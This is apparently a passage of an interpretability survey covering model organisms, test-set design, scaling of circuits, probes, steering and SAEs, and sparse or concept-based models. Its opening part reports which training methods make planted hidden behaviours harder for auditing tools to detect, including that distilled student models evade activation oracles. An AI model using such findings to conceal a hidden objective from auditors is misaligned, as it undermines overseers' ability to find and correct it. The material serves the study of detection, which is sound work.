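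### How the subject model learned a behaviour

Researchers try to set up that comparison with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to behave in some odd way. Because the experimenters know what they planted, they can check whether someone using an interpretability tool finds it. In one test, teams identified a model's hidden objective partly by inspecting SAE latents, although semantic search, a much simpler method, was also a good baseline.

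In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked whether the result depends on how the experimenters planted the behaviour. They trained 61 models of about a billion parameters each, based on OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Some were trained to treat false claims about baking cakes as true, some to favour Italian food, and some to bring up submarines in military contexts.

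They used three kinds of training data: example conversations, documents such as news articles that mention the behaviour indirectly, and preference pairs, in which the model learns to favour one answer over another. They usually trained a finished model on this data, either alone or mixed equally with unrelated text. In the most realistic version, they instead worked the behaviour into the preference data from the model's original training and repeated that stage of training.

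A tool might find one planted behaviour more easily than another because the model shows it more often. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the amount of training until the models in each group showed the behaviour at similar rates. The table covers the OLMo models that mention submarines. Its last column comes from the logit lens, which converts activations into probabilities for the next token. The researchers applied it to the average difference between the altered model's activations and the original's, then added up the probabilities of relevant words.

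| Training | Military prompts with submarines mentioned | Probability of relevant words |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs in the original training | 80.5% | 0.03 |
| Preference pairs afterwards, mixed | 77.5% | 0.10 |
| Preference pairs afterwards, alone | 74.9% | 0.21 |
| Conversations afterwards, mixed | 76.6% | 0.16 |
| Conversations afterwards, alone | 75.2% | 0.69 |

The signal differs by a factor of 20 between the first and last rows, and the model with the weakest signal shows the behaviour most often. Other tools and behaviours gave different rankings. The one fairly consistent result was that the realistic version was among the hardest to detect with steering or activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

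Mixing in unrelated text did not reliably hide a behaviour. In eight comparisons on OLMo with activation oracles, it made the behaviour harder to find in two, easier in two, and hardly changed the result in four. Rewriting the training data had a clearer effect. Models trained on newly generated text about submarines gave weaker signals than models trained on the original data, although they showed the behaviour at similar rates. Changing only the order of the data made little difference, but the team tested this on the cake facts, which their tools rarely found anyway.

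They also trained 96 "student" models on conversations produced by the altered models or by models instructed to behave the same way. Activation oracles identified the behaviour in 41.1% of attempts on the original altered models, but only 16.3% on their students. A possible reason is that the first round of training used text in an unnatural style, which leaves its own traces. The students' training conversations contain the behaviour only in the teacher's ordinary writing style, so the students may learn it without those traces.

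SAEs did poorly in this study. On general prompts, the share of relevant latents among those that changed most exceeded the estimated chance level in only one of twelve Gemma models, and only slightly (6.2% against 5.7%). On prompts about military matters, it exceeded that level in all five submarine models tested, but an investigator would already need to know which subject to ask about. The team used one SAE at one layer and estimated chance from seven control scores, so this is weak evidence about SAEs in general.

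These results show that a tool's success rate on planted behaviours depends on both the tool and how the experimenters trained the models. A test with a single training method cannot separate the two. If that method leaves strong traces, the tool may be detecting them rather than the behaviour itself. An unwanted behaviour that arises during ordinary training probably resembles the realistic version more than the easy ones, so published success rates are probably too high. That inference goes beyond the evidence, because the tests used small models with harmless habits. Most of the better results also relied on comparing the altered model with the original, and nobody has a clean original for a behaviour that developed gradually.

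### Choosing held-out distributions

A random test split measures only whether a method works on new data from the same distribution. To find out how far a result extends, a researcher must test the method on data that differ from the fitting data in the ways that matter for the claim.

1. Write down where the result should hold. "This latent detects living rooms" covers every language, while "this latent detects the English phrase" does not.
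2. List how those cases differ from the fitting data, for instance in language, format, wording, position in the prompt or subject. Build one test set per difference, so that a failure has an identifiable cause, and one that combines them.
3. Hold out whole categories. For a detector of harmful requests, keep back entire types of jailbreak, since random examples of a familiar type are too easy.
4. Look for concepts that go together in the fitting data, and collect examples of each without the other. Score these examples separately, because an average over all the data will hide them.
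5. Keep two shifted sets. Use one to choose latents, L0 and layers, and leave the other alone until the end. Validation data from the original distribution cannot show which option will survive a shift.
6. On each shifted set, also score a simple baseline and a version of the method fitted to that kind of data.
7. If the claim is about detecting hidden behaviours, vary the way the behaviour was trained into the model, match how often the models show it, and keep at least one training method for the final test.

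The refitted version in step 6 makes it possible to interpret a low score:

| Original on new data | Refitted on new data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The result transfers |
| Low | High | The original depends on something specific to its fitting data |
| Low | Low | The new data are harder, or the method cannot capture the concept there |
| High | Low | The refitted version had too little data, or the method is unstable |

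Shifted test sets are often small. With 300 examples, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, so a drop of two or three points may be sampling noise. Results also vary with the sample used for fitting. Researchers can measure how much accuracy would drop without any shift by drawing a fresh sample from the original distribution and repeating the whole procedure, including the search for latents or connections.

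## Varying the size of the model being studied

Researchers develop most interpretability methods on small language models but want to use them on large ones. They first found the circuit for indirect-object identification in a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, while some open models that people now probe and steer have more than 70 billion.

Saying that a method "scales" can mean that larger models contain the same mechanism, that the method still finds whatever mechanism is there, or that finding it remains practical. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. For example, a large model might use the same algorithm as a small one but spread it over so many components that tracing it is impractical.

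### Circuit analysis on a 70-billion-parameter model

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied existing circuit methods to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model. They studied how it answers multiple-choice exam questions, particularly how it gets from the content of the right answer to the right letter.

Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with one feedforward block and 64 attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, for a total of 5,200 components. Each component adds its output to a running total that the model converts at the end into scores for the next token, so the team could calculate each component's direct contribution to the correct letter's score. Just 45 components supplied 80% of the positive contributions. When the team copied the activations of all 45 from one question into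 a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's letter.

Explaining what these components compute was harder. Some heads attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the correct answer. The team compressed the signals that direct this attention into three dimensions without losing performance, and guessed that these signals encode "Nth item in a list". But when the team replaced A to D with random capital letters, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The explanation was therefore partly specific to the original prompts, a problem that also occurs when explaining small models.

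Lieberum and colleagues could not compare mechanisms across model sizes, because the smaller Chinchilla models lack the skill of answering multiple-choice questions. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters chose the right letter 25% and 26% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 68% for the largest model. The researchers suspect that the smaller models fail because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, rather than because the task is hard to learn. Their results show that the techniques run on a large model and find a manageable set of components, but they do not show how a mechanism changes as models grow.

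### Human judgements of nine vision models

Larger networks might be easier to interpret, since they have more units and less need to pack several features into each. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with human participants. Each participant saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images activates it more. The share of correct choices is the unit's interpretability score, and guessing gives 50%.

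More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. The responses covered 767 units in nine models, which had 6.8 to 89 million parameters and were trained on 1 million to 400 million images. Scores were around 80% when the example images were real photographs, and they did not rise with model size or training data. The newest architectures did worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest.

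Even 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two test images were the most and least activating in the dataset. With slightly less extreme images, scores fell sharply in both models the team retested.

The sizes differ by only a factor of 13, and architecture usually changed along with size. The study also scored single units, which are often polysemantic, so its results are weak evidence about SAE latents in language models. Automated interpretation scores could be used to compare language models of different sizes, but each size would need a randomised control, because the gap between trained and randomised Pythia models shrank as size grew. A trend in the scores could therefore reflect something other than what the models learned.

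### One circuit across the Pythia family

Pythia is well suited to studies of size because its models share their training data and its developers saved 154 checkpoints of each. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. They used four simple tasks, including indirect-object identification and completing a date range with a later year. For each model, checkpoint and task, they ranked the connections using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients and defined the circuit as the smallest set that achieved at least 80% of the full model's performance.

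They examined the algorithm itself only for indirect-object identification. In Pythia-160M, some heads detect the repeated name, others use that information to turn attention away from it, and a final group copies the remaining name or lowers the score of the repeated one. To check whether larger models do the same, they measured how much of the effect at each step ran through the expected heads. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. The circuits differed slightly. For instance, the one in Pythia-160M lacks one type of head that the larger models use to detect duplicate names.

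The algorithm stayed the same even when the heads that carry it out changed. One name-copying head in Pythia-160M took on its role after 4 billion training tokens and lost it at 30 billion, with no drop in the model's performance. A list of head numbers would therefore have become outdated even within one model, while the description of the algorithm remained correct.

Circuits in larger models had more components, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. The evidence for this trend is thin because Pythia has only six sizes in this range. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the correlation for the date task did. Larger models also have more components overall. Pythia-160M has 144 attention heads and Pythia-6.9B has 1,024, so a circuit can gain components while making up a smaller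 share of the model.

### In what respect two circuits are the same

These results raise the question of what it means to find the "same" circuit in another model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five axes along which a claim about one model might carry over to another:

- Functional: components in both models do the same job, wherever they are.
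- Developmental: they appear at similar points in training.
- Positional: they sit at the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- Relational: they interact with other components in the same way.
- Configurational: they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

By these criteria, the name-copying circuit in Pythia generalises functionally and relationally across model sizes. Its attention heads also emerge at similar points in training, after 2 to 8 billion tokens.

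Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on one of the simplest kinds of attention head, which attends to the previous token. Trott used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with nine seeds at each size, and calculated the average share of each head's attention that went to the previous token across a collection of English stories.

In models of all four sizes, such heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their location was less predictable, so claims about when these heads form generalise better than claims about where they are. In the 14-million-parameter model, for example, the strongest head appeared in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others.

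Larger models formed the heads slightly earlier and reached a higher peak. The difference in timing is hard to measure precisely because the checkpoints near the onset are about a factor of two apart. The higher peak may be partly an artefact, since it is the maximum over all heads and larger models have more of them. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not whether the model's predictions depend on those heads.

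### Probes on larger models

The most systematic evidence on size concerns probes. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 32 to a million labelled examples. They built six datasets of paired texts that differ only in the words that decide the label, such as a true statement and the same statement with a wrong answer. They measured probe error as 1 minus the AUC, so guessing gives an error of 0.5.

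With a million labels, error fell as a power of the number of parameters N, in billions:

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

For the true-or-false task on Qwen2.5 models, with a probe that reads every layer and token, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22. Each doubling of model size therefore cuts the error by about 14%. With a limited number of labels D, the error is higher:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

The last fraction is the share of the gap between the error from guessing and the lowest achievable error that remains for the probe. B is 3,400 here, and the factor √N means that larger models need fewer labels.

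This affects comparisons of model sizes that use a fixed set of labels. With 1,000 labels, the formula gives errors of 0.44 for the model with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.18 for the one with 72 billion, a gap of 0.26. With unlimited labels, the errors are 0.17 and 0.06, a gap of 0.12. Most of the apparent effect of size at 1,000 labels therefore comes from how quickly the probe learns rather than from the lowest error it can reach.

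Wu and Wei also fitted the laws to at least three smaller models in a family and predicted the error of the next size before measuring it. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases, compared with 54% for a straight line through the two largest fitted models. The constants differed between families. Doubling the model size multiplied the error by 0.76 for Qwen3.5 but by 0.93 for Ministral-3, so parameter count alone is a poor predictor of error across families.

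Probe error may fall as models grow because larger models know more facts, even if the concept becomes no easier to read. The true-or-false statements come from a database of facts, such as where someone served in the army, and a probe can't find the answer in a small model that never learned it. Scoring the probes only on facts that every model knows would show whether the concept itself becomes easier to read.

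Results for other concepts are less regular. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested 25 models on 67 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Probes succeeded on 13% of the datasets for Pythia-14M and 94% for Qwen3-14B, and size was the best predictor of success. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used probes to look for a pairing that the prompt had set up. Accuracy was near chance for models with 160 and 410 million parameters, but similar, at 0.65 to 0.71, for all sizes from 1 billion upwards.

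The way researchers average results can reverse a trend. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) used several types of probe to predict language learners' proficiency. The best probes improved with model size, but the average score over all layers was higher for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters than for one with 8 billion, because one type of probe did unusually badly. Without that type, the larger model was ahead by 0.002.

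### Steering on larger models

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found that steering becomes weaker as models grow. They took the average difference between activations on refusals and on compliant answers, added it to one layer at a time, and measured how much the model's choice between refusing and complying changed. They fitted this curve to the largest effect at each size, with x in billions of parameters:

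y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

The formula gives 0.21 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.09 for 13 billion and 0.08 for 70 billion. Almost all of the decline therefore occurs between the two smallest models. The curve has three adjustable constants and the study has only three model sizes, so a good fit doesn't show that the curve has the right shape.

Ali and colleagues tried every layer in every model but did not search for the best steering strength. A vector strong enough for a small model may be too weak for a large one, in which case the decline would reflect the chosen strength rather than the method. They suggest trying stronger vectors next. A fair comparison would increase the strength in each model until its general abilities fall by a fixed amount, then compare the effects on refusal.

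Other results do not show a steady decline. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites one study in which steering effectiveness varied non-linearly with size and another in which larger models were not necessarily easier to steer.

### What a larger dictionary costs

For SAEs, the cost question is how many latents and how much training a larger subject model requires. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-4 and fitted a formula for the reconstruction error with n latents, k of them active:

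L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

An error of 1 is what one would get by always predicting the average activation. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows and the second does not. At k = 32, the formula simplifies to

L ≈ 1.49 × n^(−0.16) + 0.20

so doubling the dictionary removes about 11% of the reducible error, and no dictionary gets below 0.20. The table shows what this means for two widths.

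| k | Error with 131,072 latents | Error with 16.8 million latents | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

The wider SAE has 128 times as many latents and needs more tokens to train. On GPT-4, the number of tokens until the error stopped falling grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. If compute per token is proportional to width, total compute grows as n^1.65, so the improvement in each row takes about 3,000 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues expect the relation between width and tokens to eventually stop holding, because each latent would otherwise receive less and less training.

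Their finding that larger subject models need wider SAEs comes from a series of models with GPT-4's architecture, with k held at 32. Each further doubling of the dictionary also helped the larger models less. The fixed k could explain part of this. If a larger model has more features active at once, an L0 of 32 is further below the correct value, and the earlier experiments on sparsity suggest that the SAE's latents would also be more mixed.

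On a large model, an SAE can score well on the usual measure even when its reconstructions make the model much worse at predicting text. The largest SAE, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by that measure, but GPT-4 running on the SAE's reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

### Feature manifolds

Reconstruction can keep improving with width even if the extra latents find no new features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) analyses how this could happen. A feature manifold is a feature whose values form a curve or surface, such as the circle of weekdays mentioned earlier, instead of a single direction. An SAE can cover a circle with a few latents, but adding more, each firing on a smaller arc, can lower its loss a little further.

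They model training as a choice of how many latents nᵢ to allocate to each feature i. The total loss is the sum of pᵢL(nᵢ), where pᵢ is the feature's frequency and L(nᵢ) is the loss that remains on it. They assume that frequencies fall with rank as i^(−(1+α)) and that the loss on each feature falls as n^(−β). This α is unrelated to the one for probes.

At the best allocation, one more latent must reduce the loss equally for every feature that has any. This gives

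nᵢ ∝ i^(−γ), where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

If β is larger than α, extra latents on a common feature soon stop helping, and the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents N. If β is smaller than α, common manifolds take up most of the dictionary, and the number of features found grows only as N^(1/γ). For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, 100 times as many latents would find about 25 times as many features. In one simulation, a single very common manifold left an SAE with 100 million latents representing only 3 million features.

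The loss follows a power law in both cases, so a smooth scaling curve like the one for GPT-4 does not show that new latents represent new features.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs have this problem. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, low enough to cause it. But when points also varied in their distance from the centre, as a feature's strength does in real models, SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension. This result is the best evidence that manifolds are harmless in practice. An SAE that covered a manifold finely should also have many near-duplicate latents, but few latents in public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had a near-duplicate.

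Their estimate of α is less convincing. They measured how quickly firing frequency falls with rank in two public SAEs, found exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, and inferred an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But by their definition the exponent equals −(1 + α), which would make α negative and put these SAEs in the harmless case. Firing frequencies of latents may also differ from those of the true features, so neither reading is conclusive.

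### What else changes with size

Models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too, and any of these differences can produce a false trend or hide a real one.

| Confound | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A small model from one family and a large one from another | Compare sizes within a family, then repeat in a second family |
| Tokens seen | One model trained on much more text | Compare checkpoints after equal numbers of tokens, and at equal loss |
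| Relative layer | Layer 8 of 12 against layer 8 of 32 | Sweep the layers and report depth as a fraction |
| Task skill | The smaller model cannot do the task | Use inputs that every model gets right |
| Settings not retuned | Labels, steering strength, L0 or learning rate chosen on one model | Apply the same tuning procedure at every size |

Tuning each model separately can introduce its own bias if researchers try harder on some models than others. Zimmermann and colleagues faced this problem when they created synthetic images that strongly activate a unit, because earlier researchers had tuned the technique almost entirely on GoogLeNet. They fixed a target level of activation, relative to natural images, rather than the settings. For each unit, the procedure stopped at that level and searched automatically for the setting that controls how varied the images are.

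A comparison of Pythia with Qwen2.5 shows several of the confounds at once. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that the type of attention affects circuits more than the number of parameters does. In Pythia, every attention head computes its own keys and values, the vectors that determine what it can attend to and what it copies. In Qwen2.5, groups of six or seven heads share one set of keys and values. Venkatesh switched off heads in order of importance and counted how many it took to cut performance on each task by 80%.

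| Model | Indirect object | Repeated sequence | Facts that this model knows | Facts that the whole family knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The two columns on facts show how task skill affects the comparison between model sizes. On the 84 facts that all three Pythia models know, the count has no clear trend, going from 135 in the smallest model to 50 and then to 93 in the largest. If each model is instead tested on the facts it knows, the count falls from 135 to 4, and circuits seem to become far more concentrated in larger models. But the models are then tested on different facts, since the largest knows 357 and the smallest only 91.

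The counts for the two families use different units. Switching off one shared set of keys and values in Qwen2.5 disables its whole group of heads, so an entry of 1 means six or seven heads. The indirect-object result reverses at the two larger sizes when counted by head. Qwen2.5-1.5B loses 6 of its 336 heads, or 1.8%, while Pythia-1.4B loses 2 of 384, or 0.5%. For repeated sequences, the six steps in Qwen2.5-1.5B could disable from 6 to 36 heads, so the comparison with Pythia's 22 is inconclusive. The difference on shared facts remains, at 1.8% of heads against 13%.

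Removing whole layers avoids the problem of units. On shared facts, no single layer of the two larger Pythia models accounts for more than 30% of accuracy, whereas removing attention in the first layer of the two larger Qwen models destroys more than 90%. This is evidence that the families really differ, though perhaps not in their circuits for facts. In both Qwen models, first-layer attention is also the most important group for identifying indirect objects, so it may do some basic processing that almost every task needs. Venkatesh's control cannot test this possibility, because it switched off random heads in the middle layers, which did no harm. A suitable test would be to switch off first-layer attention and measure the loss on ordinary text.

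The proposed abrupt change with size also needs more evidence. Qwen2.5-0.5B loses 36% of its accuracy on facts when first-layer attention is removed, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model loses 97%, but three sizes are too few to distinguish a sudden jump from a steep but gradual rise. The paper is also inconsistent about the smallest model, which needs eight ablations according to the text and one according to the table.

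In Pythia, the most important indirect-object head is in layer 8, then 12, then 16 as model size increases, which Venkatesh describes as a progressive shift to deeper layers. But the models have 12, 24 and 32 layers, so as a fraction of total depth the head moves earlier, from about two thirds in the smallest model to one half in the two larger ones.

None of these repairs can separate the effect of attention type from the effects of other differences between the families, including their training data, tokenizers and training recipes. Venkatesh acknowledges this. Isolating the effect of attention type would require training pairs of models at several sizes, where the two models in each pair differ only in whether their attention heads share keys and values.

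## Models built to be interpretable, at different sizes and sparsities

Researchers who train the model they study can set its size and sparsity and hold the rest of the training recipe fixed. Several teams have done this with models designed to be easier to interpret. Some impose weight sparsity, so each neuron has only a few connections. Others impose activation sparsity, so only a few neurons or features are active on each token, as with the latents of an SAE. One company trains its models to use concepts that are named from the start.

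### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small GPT-2-style transformers on Python code for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They let all weights be nonzero at first, then reduced the number they kept over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations.

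They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node in the model a switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point at which a layer reads from or writes to the model's running total. Switching a node off fixes it at its average activation over the training data (mean ablation). An optimiser sets the switches to keep as few nodes as possible while holding the loss on the task at 0.15. The circuit's size is the number of nonzero weights connecting the remaining nodes.

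At equal pretraining loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense one. Part of this difference arises because size was measured by counting connections. If ten neurons read from ten channels, a dense model has 100 connections while a sparse model may have only a dozen, so the number of neurons involved may have fallen by much less than a factor of 16. Switching off only the circuit's nodes severely harmed performance on the task, so the model depends on them.

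### A circuit with nine connections

One task is to close a string in Python. The input is an opening bracket with a single or double quote, then some text, and the model has to output the matching closing quote. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in two steps.

1. In the first feedforward layer, one neuron is positive on either kind of opening quote, which marks the quote's position. Another is positive on a double quote and negative on a single quote, which records its type.
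2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second signal to the end of the text. A positive value favours a double quote and a negative value favours a single one.

The circuit's main components have 41 connections in total, and this task uses nine of them. The team hopes that someone could trace such a circuit without knowing the task in advance. That looks harder for a second circuit, which determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, because its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The team chose examples that seemed simple, and each still took a researcher about a day.

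The team used the bracket circuit to predict a mistake in the full model. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the earlier tokens. Two open brackets among 100 tokens give the same average as one among 50, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the circuit than its small size, because the team had not fitted it to long lists.

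### Total size, nonzero weights and training tokens

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues varied the total number of weights (by changing the model's width) separately from the number of nonzero weights.

| Change | Pretraining loss | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total | Worse | Smaller |
| More weights in total, same number nonzero | Better | Smaller |
| More training tokens | Better | Usually larger |

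The second row is the most encouraging. A wider model spreads the same number of nonzero weights across more neurons, so each neuron has fewer of them.

Whether sparser weights make a model more interpretable depends on the measure. The team also tested whether they could reduce each node's activation to two values, on and off, without hurting performance on the task. A node that passes this test is easier to explain because the strength of its activation does not matter. At a fixed total size, models with more nonzero weights did better on this test, which is the opposite of the earlier finding, although the results were noisy.

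The team could not keep its models this interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge.

### Cost, faithfulness and ordinary models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. GPUs are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so zeros scattered among the weights save little computation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues think better software could reduce the compute needed, but do not expect these models ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones.

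To apply the method to an ordinary model, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type of quote. A similar edit to a signal for whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These edits show that the translated directions influence the dense model's output, but not that the dense model computes them with the same circuit as the sparse one. Both tests used the same four-layer dense model.

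Even in a sparse model, the pruned circuit may work differently from the full model. The optimiser can select any small set of nodes that performs the task, and the OpenAI team then rescales the output scores to improve the fit. A later replication, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but found evidence that the circuits do not reflect the model's computations. The OpenAI team had also found that its circuits did much worse on a stricter test, which replaces the unused nodes with their values on random text instead of their averages.

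### Activation-sparse models

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 five-layer models on simple children's stories, one for every combination of seven widths and five sparsity settings. In each feedforward block of a sparse model, only the K most active neurons stay on. If M is the number of neurons in a block divided by 256, the loss approximately follows

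loss = 1.70 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

According to this formula, making a block 2.3 times as wide offsets cutting K from 64 to 8. This figure is approximate. For the team's main model (M = 32, K = 8), the formula predicts a loss of 1.44, but the actual loss is 1.47, an error about half as large as the predicted effect of cutting K from 64 to 8 at this width.

The main model's neurons scored 0.87 on automated interpretation, where guessing gives 0.5. A dense model with the same loss scored 0.61, and one with the same width scored 0.67. Together, these controls rule out width and weaker language modelling as full explanations for the higher score. However, the team scored only one sparse model, so the sweep shows how K affects loss but not how it affects interpretability. The team also used the same seed for all 35 models.

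In this kind of model, every output of a feedforward block is a sum of at most K known vectors, so SAEs can also be tested against a known answer on real text. An SAE with the correct width and L0 reached an average best-match cosine of 0.47 with those vectors, compared with about 0.24 expected for random directions. A transcoder, which predicts the block's output from its input, reached 0.71. The SAE result supports the earlier finding from synthetic data that an SAE can miss the right directions even with the right settings.

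In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) built much larger activation-sparse models, with 205 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Before each feedforward block, their ParityTransformer rewrites the activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a fixed dictionary. The block receives only this sum, so it can't use any information the sum leaves out.

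Storing a large dictionary for every layer would take too much memory, so the model computes most directions when it needs them. Each direction has a binary number, and the sign of each entry in the direction depends on whether a chosen subset of that number's digits contains an even or odd number of ones. The resulting directions are nearly at right angles to each other. To save time, the model searches in levels, scoring a small first group of directions and then only those linked to the highest-scoring ones.

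The table compares each model with a dense model of about the same loss. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Model | Training tokens | Time per token | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205 million, two levels | 9.4× | 1.5× | 14× |
| 205 million, three levels | 9.4× | 2.1× | 19× |
| 1.3 billion, two levels | 6.7× | 1.2× | 8× |

Mack and colleagues report an overhead of 8 to 14 times at the 1.3-billion-parameter scale, but the 14 seems to come from the smaller model. This overhead is far lower than with weight sparsity, though the connections between features remain dense. The larger dense model was trained on only 3 billion tokens, or about two per parameter. Developers usually train dense models for much longer, and the overhead at the lower losses those models reach is unknown.

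The ParityTransformer's features scored slightly higher on sparse probing than TopK and Matryoshka SAEs trained on the dense model (0.80 against 0.79 and 0.77), and showed almost no absorption. They scored lower on automated interpretation (0.80 against 0.86 and 0.89). On three standard circuit tasks, changing the model's answer took fewer feature edits than with SAEs. The advantage was smallest for indirect-object identification, which depends mostly on attention, where the ParityTransformer has no sparse layer.

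### Scaling laws for models with named concepts

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained models on text that an automated system had labelled with about 33,000 concepts. They work at Guide Labs, which has a commercial interest in the results because it offers a platform built on its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B (Plant and Guo, *Introducing Clarity*, 2026).

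A concept module sits between the model's last layer and its output scores. It splits the final activation h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, u is a weighted sum of directions that the model learns without labels, and ε is the remainder. The output layer is linear, so the score of every possible token also splits exactly into three contributions. This would be true even if the concepts were meaningless, because ε is defined as whatever completes the sum. The team therefore measured four properties:

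- Concept loss is the error in detecting which named concepts occur in a passage.
- Independence loss measures how strongly k and u vary together.
- Concept contribution is the share of the output scores that comes from k and u instead of ε.
- Concept alignment is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the tokens that a concept's direction promotes match the concept's name.

The team trained two families with the module, one that predicts the next token and one that fills in masked tokens, across three orders of magnitude of compute. At each compute budget, they trained several sizes and gave the smaller models more tokens. They fitted each property m with a law in the number of parameters P and tokens D:

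m = e ± (A × P^(−α) + B × D^(−β))

The value e is the limit that the property approaches as scale increases. The sign is plus for properties that should fall and minus for those that should rise. All four properties improved with compute. The law explained 62–94% of the variation between models, while a law based on total compute alone explained 49–75%.

Concept loss and independence loss depended mainly on the number of parameters, alignment mainly on the number of tokens, and contribution on both. A developer with a fixed budget therefore can't optimise all four at once. A larger model trained on less text should be better at detecting concepts and keeping k and u separate, while a smaller one trained on more text should have concept directions that better match their names.

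The team then predicted the properties of Steerling-8B from the smaller masked-token models.

| Property | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Concept alignment | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Concept loss is a weak test, because nearly all of the 33,000 concepts are absent from any given passage, and a model that almost always answers "absent" would also have a loss close to zero. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) describes independence loss as better than predicted, but this is true only for the scaling law based on compute. The law that treats parameters and tokens separately fitted the smaller models better, and the actual independence loss was 2.5 times what that law predicted.

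The 8-billion-parameter run also had a problem that had not appeared in the smaller tests: independence loss rose to about 2.7 in the last third of pretraining. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to heavy masking and less use of the correct concept labels. They then trained the model on another 150 billion tokens, partly to fix the problem. The 1.35 trillion tokens they list for Steerling-8B include this extra training, so the value of 1.55 probably reflects it too.

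Independence loss is also hard to compare between model sizes, because it uses covariance rather than correlation. If every entry of u were half as large, the loss would fall by three quarters, even though k and u would be just as related. Some of the improvement in larger models could therefore come from the scale of their activations.

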